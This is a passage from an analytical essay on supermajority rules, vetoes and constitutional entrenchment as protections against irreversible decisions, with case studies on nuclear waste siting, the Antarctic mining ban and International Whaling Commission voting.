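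Whittington (2021), in *John C. Calhoun, Constitutionalism, and Slavery*, explains that the minority Calhoun wanted to protect was slaveholders. Calhoun first argued that a convention in a single state could nullify a federal law within its borders, unless three-quarters of the states overruled it. He later decided that the real division was between free and slave states, and wanted the slave states to have a veto as a bloc. He called slavery "a positive good", and in the *Disquisition* he denied that all people are equally entitled to liberty.

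More than half of South Carolina's people lived in slavery when Calhoun died. He did not count them as an interest, although they had more to fear from the government's decisions than anyone else. A veto for the state would have protected the power of a minority of its inhabitants to rule the majority. A concurrent majority also does nothing for people whom their own side mistreats, because each interest's own majority or leaders decide whether it consents.

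Whittington thinks we can separate Calhoun's analysis from his motive. Calhoun's warning that party loyalty would overwhelm the separation of powers has held up well, but his remedy has not, since widespread vetoes seem more likely to produce gridlock than consensus. He also kept changing his mind about which interests should have a veto. *Calhoun's concurrent majority as a generality norm* is more sympathetic, and presents his vetoes as a practical way to achieve Buchanan's later ideal of laws that do not discriminate between groups. But somebody has to decide which groups count before any of them can use a veto, and Calhoun's choice shows how important that decision is.

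A veto could be given only to people who would suffer an irreversible loss, and only over decisions that might cause it. Residents of a valley that a dam would flood meet this test. Slaveholders do not, because they stood to lose wealth and power, while the people they enslaved were losing their lives and families. The test does not settle every case, since a landowner can claim that her way of life is irreplaceable too. And people not yet born, who may have the most to lose from a permanent decision, cannot use a veto.

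### Votes on behalf of people not yet born

Someone alive today has to invoke any constitutional clause that protects future generations. Ekeli (2009), in *Constitutional Experiments*, proposed giving that role to any third of a country's legislators. If they believed a bill could seriously harm future generations, they could delay its final passage until after the next election or demand a referendum, held between one and two years later so that voters had time to study the question.

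Both powers are submajority rules of the kind Vermeule described. In a legislature of 100 seats, 34 members could make the majority wait and defend the bill in public, but a simple majority of legislators or voters would still make the final decision.

The 34 members would first have to present a plausible case that the bill threatens posterity. Anyone who denied the threat would then bear the burden of proof. If enough other legislators objected (Ekeli suggests a tenth of the members), a constitutional court would decide whether the delay or referendum could go ahead.

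He compares this with two earlier proposals. The German political scientist Tine Stein suggested an ecological council that could delay bills it considered harmful to the environment. The British political theorist Andrew Dobson wanted to reserve some seats in the legislature for representatives of future generations. Environmental organisations would choose these representatives from their own members.

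| | Who acts for future people | How they get the role | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein's ecological council | A separate chamber | The legislature elects them for a single nine-year term | Recommend changes and delay bills |
| Dobson's reserved seats | A few special legislators | Environmentalists elect them | Propose bills and vote like other members |
| Ekeli's submajority rules | Any third of the ordinary legislators | All voters elect them in the usual way | Delay a bill until after an election, or require a referendum |

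Stein wanted her council's members to be free of party pressure, so her proposal barred them from standing again. Ekeli replies that the parties in the legislature would choose the members, and would pick more loyal people if the council had more power. Stein did not specify how long the council could delay a bill.

Dobson's plan gives environmentalists two votes and everyone else one. He thought they might give up their ordinary vote in exchange for the one cast for future people, since that vote would largely support present environmental policies too. Ekeli (2016), in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, also objects that environmentalists are not the only people who care about future people, and that they have no special knowledge of what future people need from pension or budget policy. Ekeli adds that if their representatives held only 5%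 or 10% of the seats, they could trade votes and raise arguments but could not slow down a determined majority.

His own rules do not name a spokesperson for people who are not yet born. He admits that nobody can truly represent them, because they cannot choose or dismiss their representatives. He therefore lets any sufficiently large group of elected legislators speak for them, and leaves others free to argue that the group is mistaken. But if more than two-thirds of the legislators are short-sighted, nobody can use the rules, so they fail when they are most needed.

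Legislators might also pretend to care about posterity to obstruct a bill they dislike. Ekeli relies on the court to reject false claims and on voters to punish obvious ones. He adds that even a hypocritical objection can start a useful debate, since the objectors have to talk about the future to make it.

These safeguards seem weak when a minority values delay more than its reputation. A delay until the next election holds up the majority for a few months if it comes late in the term, but for four years or more if it comes early, and a government that expects to lose the election may never pass the bill. The court would not be much of an obstacle either, because it has to decide whether a harm is plausible, and someone can describe a plausible long-term harm for almost any energy, tax or immigration law.

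Ekeli prefers delay to an absolute veto because he does not think a minority knows better than the majority what will happen. A minority may sincerely believe that a bill is dangerous and be wrong. Delay gives both sides time to collect evidence and propose alternatives. He also thinks a decision is not fully legitimate if it is made without considering the people it affects. Once legislators and the public have considered those people, he thinks the majority should be free to act.

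This is persuasive if the danger comes from haste or ignorance. If present voters understand the danger and are willing to let their descendants bear it, a referendum puts the decision to the wrong people, and the irreversible act happens a few years later. Ekeli's case rests on the hope that debate will change what voters want, and he says it is an open question how far it would.

Ekeli's rules apply only to bills. A third of the legislators could delay a law that allowed a new coal mine, but they could not force a vote on a law to close one. Ekeli discusses a case in which a majority wants more nuclear power to slow global warming and a minority fears the risks to later generations. He does not see a serious problem, because the debate stays open. But greenhouse gases would accumulate during the debate, and some of the people the delay was meant to protect would have to live with them.

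### Three places asked to take nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel remains dangerous for many thousands of years, and most countries that have it plan to bury it deep underground. Once the tunnels are sealed, nobody can easily remove the burden on the people who live nearby or on those who will live there later. The United States, Finland and Sweden each gave local people a formal right to object, but the strength of that right differed greatly.

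In 1987 the US Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study. By law, the state could object to the final choice, but simple majorities in both houses could override the objection. President George W. Bush recommended the site in February 2002, and Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, objected in April. The House voted to override him in May. In July the Senate voted 60 to 39 to take up the override resolution, then passed it without a recorded vote. If the law had required a two-thirds majority in each house, and senators had voted the same way on the resolution itself, Nevada's objection would have stood.

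Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gives the host municipality an absolute veto over a nuclear waste repository. Posiva, which Finnish power companies own, studied four places before choosing Eurajoki, on the west coast, which already had two nuclear reactors. Sweden also requires the municipality's approval. Its nuclear industry's waste company, SKB, chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, where three reactors were already running.

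| | Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Eurajoki, Finland | Östhammar, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local decision | Governor objected, April 2002 | Council approved 20–7, January 2000 | Council approved 38–7, October 2020 |
| National decision | House overrode the objection 306–117, Senate by voice vote, 2002 | Parliament approved 159–3, May 2001 | Government approved, January 2022 |
| Compensation | $10m a year, then $20m a year once waste arrived, if Nevada gave up its right to object; it never accepted | Posiva leased a manor house from the municipality and lent it money for a new old people's home; the municipality also gains property tax | A 2009 deal worth up to 2bn kronor for two candidate municipalities, with three-quarters for the one not chosen |
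| What followed | Licence application in 2008; the government abandoned the project from 2010 and no repository opened | Construction licence in 2015, application to operate in 2021, trial run without spent fuel from 2024 | Construction began in January 2025; SKB expects to start burying fuel in the late 2030s |

Nevada's right to object resembled one of Ekeli's delays more than a veto, because it required Congress to vote in public but left the decision to a simple majority. The extra vote did not change the outcome in 2002. Nevada's politicians then fought the project for years in the courts and in Congress, where Nevada senator Harry Reid became majority leader in 2007. The Obama administration withdrew its support, and Congress stopped funding the work. The fuel is still at dozens of sites, and the government has paid power companies more than $10bn in damages for failing to collect it.

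Congress could override Nevada's refusal but could not get the repository built, while the two places that were free to refuse both agreed. A veto may make people more willing to negotiate, because they can let a company investigate without fear of losing control. Östhammar's council allowed SKB to start drilling almost two decades before its final vote, and could have said no at any point. Nevada had the opposite incentive, because accepting the compensation on offer would have required it to give up its right to object.

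The Swedish deal also made the money look less like a bribe. Östhammar, which SKB chose, received a quarter of it, and Oskarshamn received three quarters because it was not chosen. The municipalities signed the agreement before they knew which of them SKB would choose, much as Buchanan and Tullock's voter picks a rule before she knows which side she will be on.

But Swedish municipalities also used their freedom to refuse. In the 1990s SKB looked for a site in the north, where voters in Storuman rejected further studies in 1995 by more than two to one, and voters in Malå rejected them by a narrower margin in 1997. SKB gave up on both and later concentrated on places that already had nuclear plants. Eurajoki and Östhammar were among the few municipalities where many people already worked in the industry and trusted it, rather than typical municipalities persuaded by having a veto. A search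 that moves on after every refusal will tend to end in such a place.

Nevada differed from both in several other ways. It had no nuclear power stations, and Congress wanted it to take waste from states that had them. Its people had lived beside the government's nuclear weapons tests, and the Department of Energy, which was responsible for the repository, had also inherited the weapons programme. The Nordic companies had a better reputation with their neighbours and far less fuel to bury.

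The level of government that held the right to object may have mattered as much as how secure the right was. Officials in Nye County, where Yucca Mountain stands, have supported going ahead with licensing. If the county had held the veto, it might have accepted the repository on terms much like Eurajoki's. People in Las Vegas, about 90 miles away, would then have complained that a few thousand of their neighbours had accepted a risk for the whole state. The answer in Sweden might also have been different if a whole region had voted instead of Östhammar.

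The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an American repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico, opened without a local veto and has buried waste from the weapons programme since 1999. The state could regulate some of the waste but couldn't veto the plant, and the town wanted the jobs. This suggests that local support matters more than the legal right to refuse. There are too few cases, with too many differences between them, to say how much a secure veto contributed to the result in Finland and Sweden. But the Finnish and Swedish cases are evidence against the fear that a local veto must lead to permanent deadlock.

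### Sweden's exception for waste

The Swedish veto was never as secure as the Finnish one. When Östhammar voted, Sweden's Environmental Code already let the government overrule a municipality in exceptional cases involving nuclear waste. The government had not used this power to impose a repository on anyone, and SKB had promised to build only where it was welcome. The councillors may have found a long record of respecting refusals as reassuring as an absolute right.

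Parliament rewrote the rules in *Lag om regeringens godkännande av kärntekniska anläggningar* (2026), which took effect on 17 June that year. The law lets developers apply for the government's approval of a nuclear facility at an early stage, and requires every municipality in the planned area to agree first. A municipality's agreement lasts five years. The government can approve a facility for storing or disposing of nuclear waste without that agreement if the facility is of exceptional national importance and no other site is more suitable. It cannot do so if a suitable site is available in another municipality that would probably accept the facility.

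The last condition deals well with holdouts. The government can overrule a municipality's refusal only when no other municipality with a suitable site will take the waste, which is when the last one could otherwise ask almost any price. But there may be no willing municipality because they all have good reason to refuse.

One Riksdag motion opposed the override as a direct rejection of local self-government, and argued that a municipality that takes responsibility for waste for thousands of years should not have to fear that the state will overrule it. A committee report to the Riksdag (2026) recommended the bill on 28 April, despite reservations from the Social Democrats and three smaller parties.

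The law gives a municipality a firmer right to refuse a reactor, which its owners can dismantle after some decades, than to refuse a repository, which will remain indefinitely. If the purpose of a veto is to protect people from irreversible burdens, this is the wrong way round. The government's best defence is that a country can do without another reactor, but its existing waste has to go somewhere. If every municipality refuses, the waste stays in storage that each later generation must guard and maintain, and the people living near it may never have agreed to keep it permanently.

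Sweden has removed the municipal veto over uranium mines. Parliament lifted its ban on uranium extraction in November 2025, according to the Swedish government's *Kommunalt veto mot uranbrytning* (2026). On 11 June 2026, Parliament also voted to stop treating uranium mines as nuclear facilities, so they no longer need a municipality's explicit consent (Dalton, *Swedish Vote Creates Framework For Uranium Mine Development*, 2026).

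The new approval process does not reopen the decision in Östhammar, because it does not apply to facilities that already have a permit. But SKB designed the Forsmark repository for fuel from Sweden's existing reactors. If Sweden builds the new reactors its government wants, it will need somewhere to put their waste, and the municipality it asks will know that the government may be able to overrule a refusal.

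## The case for entrenchment

Sweden's parliament rewrote the municipal veto in 2026 through an ordinary law. If the veto had been part of the constitution, parliament would have had to pass the same text twice, with an election in between. The usual argument for making a rule hard to change is that people know they will sometimes decide badly and can protect themselves beforehand.

### Binding yourself and binding others

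In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Philosophers call this precommitment, which means limiting your future choices because you expect your judgement to be worse then.

*Ulysses Unbound* (2000), by the political theorist Jon Elster, quotes Spinoza applying the idea of self-binding to states. Spinoza thought of fundamental laws as a king's permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse an order that breaks those laws are still obeying the king, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by leaving him tied up. The argument is strongest for irreversible decisions, because a parliament that makes one in a panic can't undo it after calming down.

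Elster once came close to claiming that constitutions are precommitments and that societies ought to make them. In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000), he explained that a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip had helped to change his mind: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view. He pointed out that Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in the rowers' ears. A person who fears temptation has a part of himself that plans ahead, but no part of a society has a special claim to speak for the whole. A majority that says it is protecting the country from future panic may simply be constraining its rivals.

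Elster also doubted whether constitutions can bind anyone. Ulysses had a rope and a crew who couldn't hear him, whereas a society usually has nothing outside itself to hold it to its promises. But a rule can still work if breaking it has unpleasant consequences. In Elster's earlier book, a smoker tells her friends that she is giving up, so she will face sarcastic comments if she smokes again.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who told them to tie him up or the one who begs to be released. They can be fairly sure, because he warned them what the song would do. Judges who have to overrule a newly elected parliament can't be as sure, because it may have changed its mind for good reasons. People also often write constitutions just after a war or a revolution, when emotions are strong.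 This doesn't fit the traditional view described by Elster (2003) in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, that precommitment is a "cold" decision that forestalls "hot" ones.

The argument for entrenchment is most convincing when a group can name the pressure it expects and has reason to think it will pass. Ulysses, for example, knew the Sirens' song would tempt him only while his ship was within earshot, so he had his crew tie him to the mast until they had sailed past.

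### Four ways to make a rule hard to change

Constitution-writers have several ways to entrench a rule, and these protect against different mistakes.

| Method | What a change requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Higher amendment threshold | A supermajority, such as two-thirds | A large majority may be frightened or partisan |
| Second vote after an election | Approval by two successive parliaments | The mistake may outlast the election |
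| Fixed term of years | Nothing works until the term ends | Nobody can correct a bad rule early |
| Unamendable clause | No lawful amendment is possible | People may have to replace the whole constitution |

Suppose an assembly votes every year on an irreversible step. In a normal year 40% of members support it, but one year in ten brings a panic in which support rises to 60%. Under simple majority, the step has an 88% chance of passing within 20 years, while a two-thirds threshold would stop it. If panics raised support to 70%, the two-thirds threshold would no longer stop it. Requiring a confirming vote four years later, after an election, would still cut the chance to about 17%, because the step would need a second panic in the year of that vote. This assumes that panics are independent, and a single panic lasting five years could carry the step through both votes.

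The original US Constitution entrenched a provision for a fixed term. Congress could not ban the import of enslaved people before 1808, and Article V barred any amendment to that rule until the same year. Congress banned the trade as soon as it could, but by then ships had brought in tens of thousands more Africans, and no later vote could undo what had happened to them. So entrenchment can also protect people who are doing irreversible harm.

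The best-known unamendable clause is article 79(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. Under article 79(2), two-thirds of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states, can amend most of the text. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, their participation in principle in making laws, or the principles in articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and article 20 establishes a democratic and social federal state. The drafters of the 1949 text had seen the Nazis strip the previous constitution of its force.

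German lawyers generally hold that article 79(3) of the Basic Law also protects itself from amendment. If it did not, two-thirds of the legislators could delete it and then amend whatever it had protected. In many other countries this two-step route is open, at least in theory. Article 146 still refers to a new constitution that the German people might freely adopt, but replacing a constitution is a much bigger step than amending one.

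Germany's framers could not control how judges would later use the clause. The Federal Constitutional Court now relies on it to limit how much power Germany may hand to the European Union, which was not the framers' concern in 1949.

The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai examined 735 past and present constitutions and found unamendable clauses in 28% of them. In the constitutions in force since the Second World War, fewer than 30% of these clauses concern basic rights. Clauses protecting the form of government are more common. More than 100 constitutions protect a republic, and some protect a monarchy.

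Irreversibility is a poor reason for most of these clauses, since a country can change from a republic to a monarchy and back again. It is a better reason for protecting elections, because a majority that abolishes them takes away a later majority's means of restoring them. People who want them back may then have to risk their lives.

### The Antarctic mining ban

Governments nearly allowed mining in Antarctica. In June 1988, after six years of negotiation, they concluded a convention that would have permitted it under strict controls. The convention could enter into force only if every state with a territorial claim in Antarctica joined. In May 1989 Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that his country would not sign, and France soon took the same position. In October 1991 governments instead adopted *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, usually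 called the Madrid Protocol, which took effect on 14 January 1998. Article 7 bans all mineral activity except scientific research.

The ban on Antarctic mining has no end date, though many people believe it expires in 2048. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls the "50-year ban" a common misconception. In 2016 the treaty's members passed a resolution to correct it, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016). They warned against it again in the Helsinki Declaration of 2023, which Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* describes.

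The procedure for amending the Protocol, set out in Article 25, changes in 2048. Decisions about Antarctica belong to the Consultative Parties, the states entitled to take part in the Antarctic Treaty's decision-making meetings. There were 26 when governments adopted the Protocol in 1991, and 29 in 2024. From 14 January 2048, any one of them can ask for a conference to review how the Protocol is working.

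| | Ordinary amendment, possible at any time | Amendment at a review conference, from 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| States that must adopt it | All Consultative Parties | A majority of the Protocol's parties, including three-quarters of the 1991 Consultative Parties (20 of 26) |
| States that must ratify it | All Consultative Parties | Three-quarters of the Consultative Parties, including all 26 from 1991 |
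| Extra condition for lifting the mining ban | A binding legal regime for mining must be in force | The amendment must include such a regime |
| Right to withdraw if ratification stalls | None | Any party may give notice after three years and leaves two years later |

The review conference makes a change easier to adopt but hardly easier to bring into force. The three states that became Consultative Parties after 1991 lose their veto under this procedure, but each of the original 26 can still block a change by refusing to ratify it. Because those 26 make up about 90% of the 29 Consultative Parties, the requirement that three-quarters ratify adds nothing. It would matter only if there were at least 35 Consultative Parties.

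The withdrawal route makes a bigger difference. Suppose a conference meets in 2048 and 25 of the 26 original states vote to allow mining under an agreed regime. One state refuses to ratify, so the ban stays in force. In 2051 any party may announce that it is leaving, and in 2053 it is free of the ban. A single state can't get out just by asking for a review, because the conference must first adopt an amendment to article 7. But 20 of the original states, with enough others to make a majority, can adopt one, and every party may then leave if it isn't ratified. Negotiators added this exit after the United States objected to an earlier draft under which one country could have blocked any change indefinitely.

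The requirement for a replacement regime prevents a gap in the law. If governments simply repealed article 7, there would be no agreed rules about who could mine or where, on a continent where seven states claim territory that most others do not recognise. The regime must include a way to decide whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions, and it must safeguard the interests of states on both sides of the dispute over territory. The explanatory notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013) confirm that even a unanimous amendment before 2048 could not lift the ban without such a regime. As the failure of the 1988 convention shows, this is a demanding condition. (Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence would also have to decide what must be in place before others could lift it.)

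The Madrid Protocol partly fits the story of Ulysses. Nobody was mining in Antarctica, so governments could give up the prospect of mining there before they or their companies depended on the income. But they also bound others, because article 22 requires a state that wants to become a Consultative Party to join the Protocol first, even though it had no say in writing it.

Whether 1989 was a calm moment is also debatable. An Argentine ship, the *Bahía Paraíso*, spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula that January, and the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in March. A supporter of mining could argue that alarm about these accidents produced the ban, and that people might judge mining more calmly in 2048. This is a reason to allow a review, but it doesn't show that the ban was a mistake.

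### May one generation bind the next?

Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to make permanent laws. "The earth belongs always to the living generation", he wrote to James Madison on 6 September 1789. He proposed that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, and said that enforcing one any longer would be "an act of force and not of right". According to the mortality tables he used, most of the adults who had adopted it would be dead by then.

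Jefferson argued that letting later generations repeal laws they disliked was no substitute for having laws expire, because unequal representation, factions, bribery and checks on legislation could all frustrate a majority that wanted a change. Madison worried that if a government lapsed on a fixed date, the country might be left without one, and that regular renewals would stir up factions. He thought that people who leave a law in place tacitly consent to it.

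Madison's point about consent works much better under simple majority rule. If 60% of the public wants to repeal a rule and the constitution requires two-thirds, we can't infer consent from the rule's survival. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a minority of our fellow citizens should be able to prevent amendments.

A report for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, offers another reply to Jefferson for irreversible decisions. In *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026) suggest that climate change alters his question, which may now be whether failing to act binds later generations even more severely than a constitution would. On this view, a generation that mines Antarctica and damages it permanently has decided the matter for everyone who comes after, while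 a ban leaves the minerals in the ground under a rule that later generations can still change.

The reply depends on whether later generations really can lift the ban. If people today take the irreversible step, their successors have one possibility, whereas a ban they can lift leaves them two. A ban that nobody can ever lift also leaves them only one, so the first generation makes a permanent choice whichever way it decides, and Jefferson's objection applies to both. People can still defy a law, while they can't reverse an extinction, but that is not much comfort if defying the law takes a revolution, since revolutions often kill many people.

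The Antarctic mining ban would be close to permanent if ending it required the consent of all 26 original states. The right to withdraw gives a large majority a way around a single government that refuses to lift the ban, which makes the reply to Jefferson much stronger. Environmentalists may reasonably see this right as the Protocol's weak point, since a single state that left and started mining could do permanent damage. A drafter who wants the ban to be legitimate in Jefferson's terms has to accept some of that risk.

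The reply supports entrenching bans on irreversible acts, but it gives no reason to entrench a flag, a tax rate or a form of government that later voters could restore. It also doesn't justify a ban that itself leads to a permanent loss, as a ban on capturing the last wild animals of a dying species might. And people who die before a ban is lifted never get the benefits it denied them.

Condorcet wanted each generation to have a scheduled chance to revise its constitution. This seems a better answer to Jefferson's objection than automatic expiry, because the ban stays in force unless people decide to lift it. The Antarctic review conference comes fairly close to this, but it is available only after 50 years, compared with Jefferson's 19, and someone has to request it.

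### Clauses that protect future generations

Fewer than ten national constitutions mentioned future generations before the late 1960s. By 2021 more than half did, according to a count that Averchenkova and colleagues cite. The clauses vary widely in legal force. Kenya's preamble mentions sustaining the environment for future generations, which may influence judges but creates no duty by itself. Malawi's constitution lists the rights of future generations among the goals of government policy. The Dominican Republic makes it a duty of the state to protect the environment for them, and Bolivia gives individuals and groups of present and future generations the right to a healthy environment.

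For irreversible harms, being able to go to court beforehand matters most. Kenya's 2010 constitution lets a person sue when someone is likely to violate the right to a clean and healthy environment, without showing that anyone has suffered a loss. This goes further than Ekeli's submajority rules, which can only delay a bill or send it to a referendum, but it leaves judges to decide how likely a harm has to be.

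Germany's clause, article 20a of the Basic Law, tells the state to protect the natural foundations of life because of its responsibility towards future generations. It is not on the list in article 79(3), so two-thirds of both chambers could repeal it. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the cut in emissions until after 2030, which would then force drastic limits on people's freedom. Parliament tightened its targets within months. The court's reasoning is very close to the reply to Jefferson, but it based its ruling on the rights of the living complainants, some of them young, and not on any rights of the unborn.

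Other clauses limit public debt, the starting point of Jefferson's argument. Germany put a strict limit in its constitution in 2009. In March 2025 the outgoing Bundestag loosened it by a two-thirds vote, about three weeks after an election had given parties outside the deal enough seats to block the change in the new parliament. Debt is a weaker case for entrenchment than extinction or a ruined ecosystem, because a later government can repay it, and borrowing to prevent a permanent loss may leave future people better off.

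Averchenkova and colleagues acknowledge that a clause achieves little without political will and capable institutions, and that ordinary legislation is sometimes better because it is easier to adapt. Their count therefore measures only how popular the idea has become. To estimate how many irreversible losses these clauses have prevented, we would have to compare similar countries with and without the clauses.

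### Entrenchment and political stability

*Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules* (Rodriguez and Weingast, 2025) argues that all successful constitutions limit how much a group can lose when its opponents take power. A powerful group that feels threatened may support a coup or another unconstitutional step. Rules that protect it from the majority make such a step less attractive. A constitution can protect nobody if it collapses, so people who believe in majority rule have their own reason to accept some limits on majorities.

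Chile's return to democracy fits this account. In 1989 the negotiators kept the appointed senators and left the armed forces largely autonomous, which probably made another coup less likely. Later amendments removed most of these privileges. The US slave-trade clause was a similar bargain that helped bring the Deep South states into the union.

Both examples also show the limits of the argument as a defence of entrenchment for irreversible decisions. Rodriguez and Weingast focus on groups that can disrupt the constitution. Enslaved people had far more at stake than slave traders but much less power to disrupt the bargain, and people not yet born have none. Stability may therefore favour entrenching the privileges of those who threaten others with irreversible harm.

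An unamendable clause also normally lasts only as long as the constitution that contains it. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied the constitutions written since 1789 and found that only about half lasted longer than 19 years, the lifespan Jefferson proposed, and that constitutions that are easier to adapt tend to last longer. This correlation may exist because stable countries find it easier to agree on amendments. But it suggests that someone who wants a ban to last for a century might do better with a demanding amendment procedure than with a clause that nobody can change.

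## Do supermajority rules prevent irreversible loss or protect the status quo?

The ban on Antarctic mining protects the continent because nobody was mining there when governments adopted it. If mines had already been open, the same amendment procedure would have protected them. Critics think all supermajority rules work this way, preventing irreversible loss only when the status quo happens to be safe. McGann makes one version of this criticism, that high thresholds favour people who like the status quo. The option-value models are consistent with part of it, since they rely on the assumption that the status quo is the option a group can still leave later.

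Whether a supermajority requirement helps depends on whether a later vote could undo the change and whether doing nothing could also cause a permanent loss.

| | A later vote could undo the change | No later vote could undo the change |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing is safe | The rule mainly protects people who like things as they are (a new tax) | The rule helps prevent irreversible loss (felling an ancient forest) |
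| Doing nothing risks a permanent loss | The rule makes the loss more likely (a lower catch limit for a dying species) | Either choice may be irreversible (destroying the last smallpox stocks) |

Defenders of supermajority rules usually have cases like the forest in mind, while critics think of cases like the dying species.

### Precaution on both sides

The strong precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on people who create a risk. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that inaction creates risks too. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until she is sure it is safe protects patients from side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease. Sunstein calls the principle "literally paralyzing" because it forbids approving the drug, withholding it and compromising. He thinks it seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks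 and overlook the others.

A supermajority rule does not contradict itself in this way, because it always produces an outcome. If a proposal falls short, things stay as they are. But the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a change, regardless of how the risks are divided between changing and not changing. An assembly that requires a two-thirds vote to approve the new drug has decided in advance to give its side effects more weight than the disease.

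That may be the right decision. If the drug treats hay fever and might cause heart failure, a high threshold for approval makes sense because heart failure is much worse than untreated hay fever. If the drug treats a deadly infection, the same comparison may support a low threshold. Sunstein's objection is compatible with comparing harms in this way, and refutes only the idea that a high threshold is cautious in itself.

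### The reversal test

People who compare harms may still be biased towards what they already have. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers asked them to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% preferred the other group's better service at its higher price. Some customers may have bought equipment to suit their supply, but such a large difference between the groups' preferences is hard to explain without some attachment to the status quo.

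Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for status-quo bias. If someone thinks increasing a quantity would make things worse, we ask her whether decreasing it would too. If she says yes, she has to explain why the present amount is better than a little more or a little less. Most possible amounts are not better than those on either side of them, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. If she cannot explain it, we have reason to suspect the bias.

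Their main example is a safe way of raising human intelligence. Many people oppose this, though they would also oppose lowering intelligence. But the test does not always favour change. Making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit, so people can reasonably oppose both that and making everyone shorter. Bostrom and Ord also accept that a small possible gain may not be worth a large possible loss.

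They do not discuss voting rules, but the test is easy to apply to one. Suppose a commission limits the catch of a whale species to 100 a year and needs three-quarters of the votes to change the limit. A delegate defends this threshold because a mistaken increase could wipe out the species. To apply the test, we ask her why a cut from 100 to 80 should also need three-quarters. The danger of extinction is a reason to make increases difficult, but not cuts. She might say that a sudden cut would ruin crews who have just bought boats. That is a reasonable concern about the harm a sudden change can do, but it has nothing to do with irreversible loss. If preventing extinction is her only reason, she should want a rule that requires three-quarters of the votes to raise the limit and a simple majority to lower it.

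Under the new rule, though, a bare majority could cut the limit to zero, and three-quarters would then have to agree before anyone could hunt again, even if the whales were plentiful. The commission could avoid this by making each cut lapse after, say, ten years unless a majority renewed it.

Bostrom and Ord's second test shows that "status quo" can mean two things. They imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, so people take a permanent treatment to offset it. Years later the poison disappears, and intelligence is about to rise above its old level. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. If people are right to accept the rise, Bostrom and Ord argue, the treatment would have been worth taking even without the poison. At that point, preserving the status quo could mean adding poison to keep intelligence at its old level, or doing nothing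 and letting it rise.

Voting rules have the same ambiguity. If hunters take 100 whales a year and the population is shrinking by 5% a year, it will halve in about 14 years. Keeping the number of whales steady would require a lower limit, but a three-quarters rule protects the number written in the regulations. (People who disagree about AI also disagree about whether its status quo is today's systems or continued development.)

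The reversal test works best for quantities that can move a little in either direction, and is less useful for a yes-or-no choice such as whether to destroy the last tiger. Irreversibility can also justify a preference for the status quo that might otherwise look like bias. Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty alone is no reason to resist a change, because the results may be better or worse than expected. That is right if the group has to decide once and for all. But if it can learn more first and could not undo the change, the option-value argument gives it a reason to wait, even if the status quo is far from ideal.

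### Whaling before and after the moratorium

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) has used the same voting rule to regulate a large hunt and to maintain a ban. Under its 1946 convention, changing the catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, while most other decisions need a simple majority. A government that objects to a new limit within 90 days does not have to obey it.

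At first, the three-quarters rule protected whaling. The Antarctic limit started at 16,000 "blue whale units" a season, with one blue whale counting as much as two fin whales or six sei whales. No species had its own limit, so fleets could keep killing blue whales as they became rare. In 1963, scientists appointed by the IWC recommended fully protecting blue and humpback whales and sharply cutting the fin whale catch. The IWC set a limit of 10,000 units for the next season. In 1964, no proposed limit won three-quarters of the votes, so there was no official limit. The countries with Antarctic fleets agreed among themselves on 8,000 units, but they couldn't find enough whales to reach it.

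By the early 1970s only a few hundred Antarctic blue whales were left, down from more than 200,000 before industrial whaling. The three-quarters rule was only partly to blame. A simple majority might have passed stricter limits, but whaling countries could have objected to them or left the IWC, as Norway and the Netherlands did in 1959. Soviet fleets also concealed nearly 180,000 of the whales they killed.

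A proposal to suspend commercial whaling first won a majority in 1973, by eight votes to five, but failed because it needed ten of the 13 votes. Over the next nine years the IWC grew from about 15 members to nearly 40, and most of the new members did not hunt whales. Any government can join, so supporters of a moratorium could outvote the same few opponents by recruiting more countries. In July 1982 the IWC adopted a moratorium, to take effect from 1986, by 25 votes to seven (78% of the votes cast), with five abstentions. It would have failed if two of the countries that abstained had voted against it.

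The moratorium set commercial catch limits at zero and called for a review by 1990. It had no provision for the limits to lapse if members could not agree on new ones, so the three-quarters rule now protected a ban. In 2006, members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect because lifting the ban required a three-quarters majority. If all of today's 89 members voted, any 23 could keep the ban in place.

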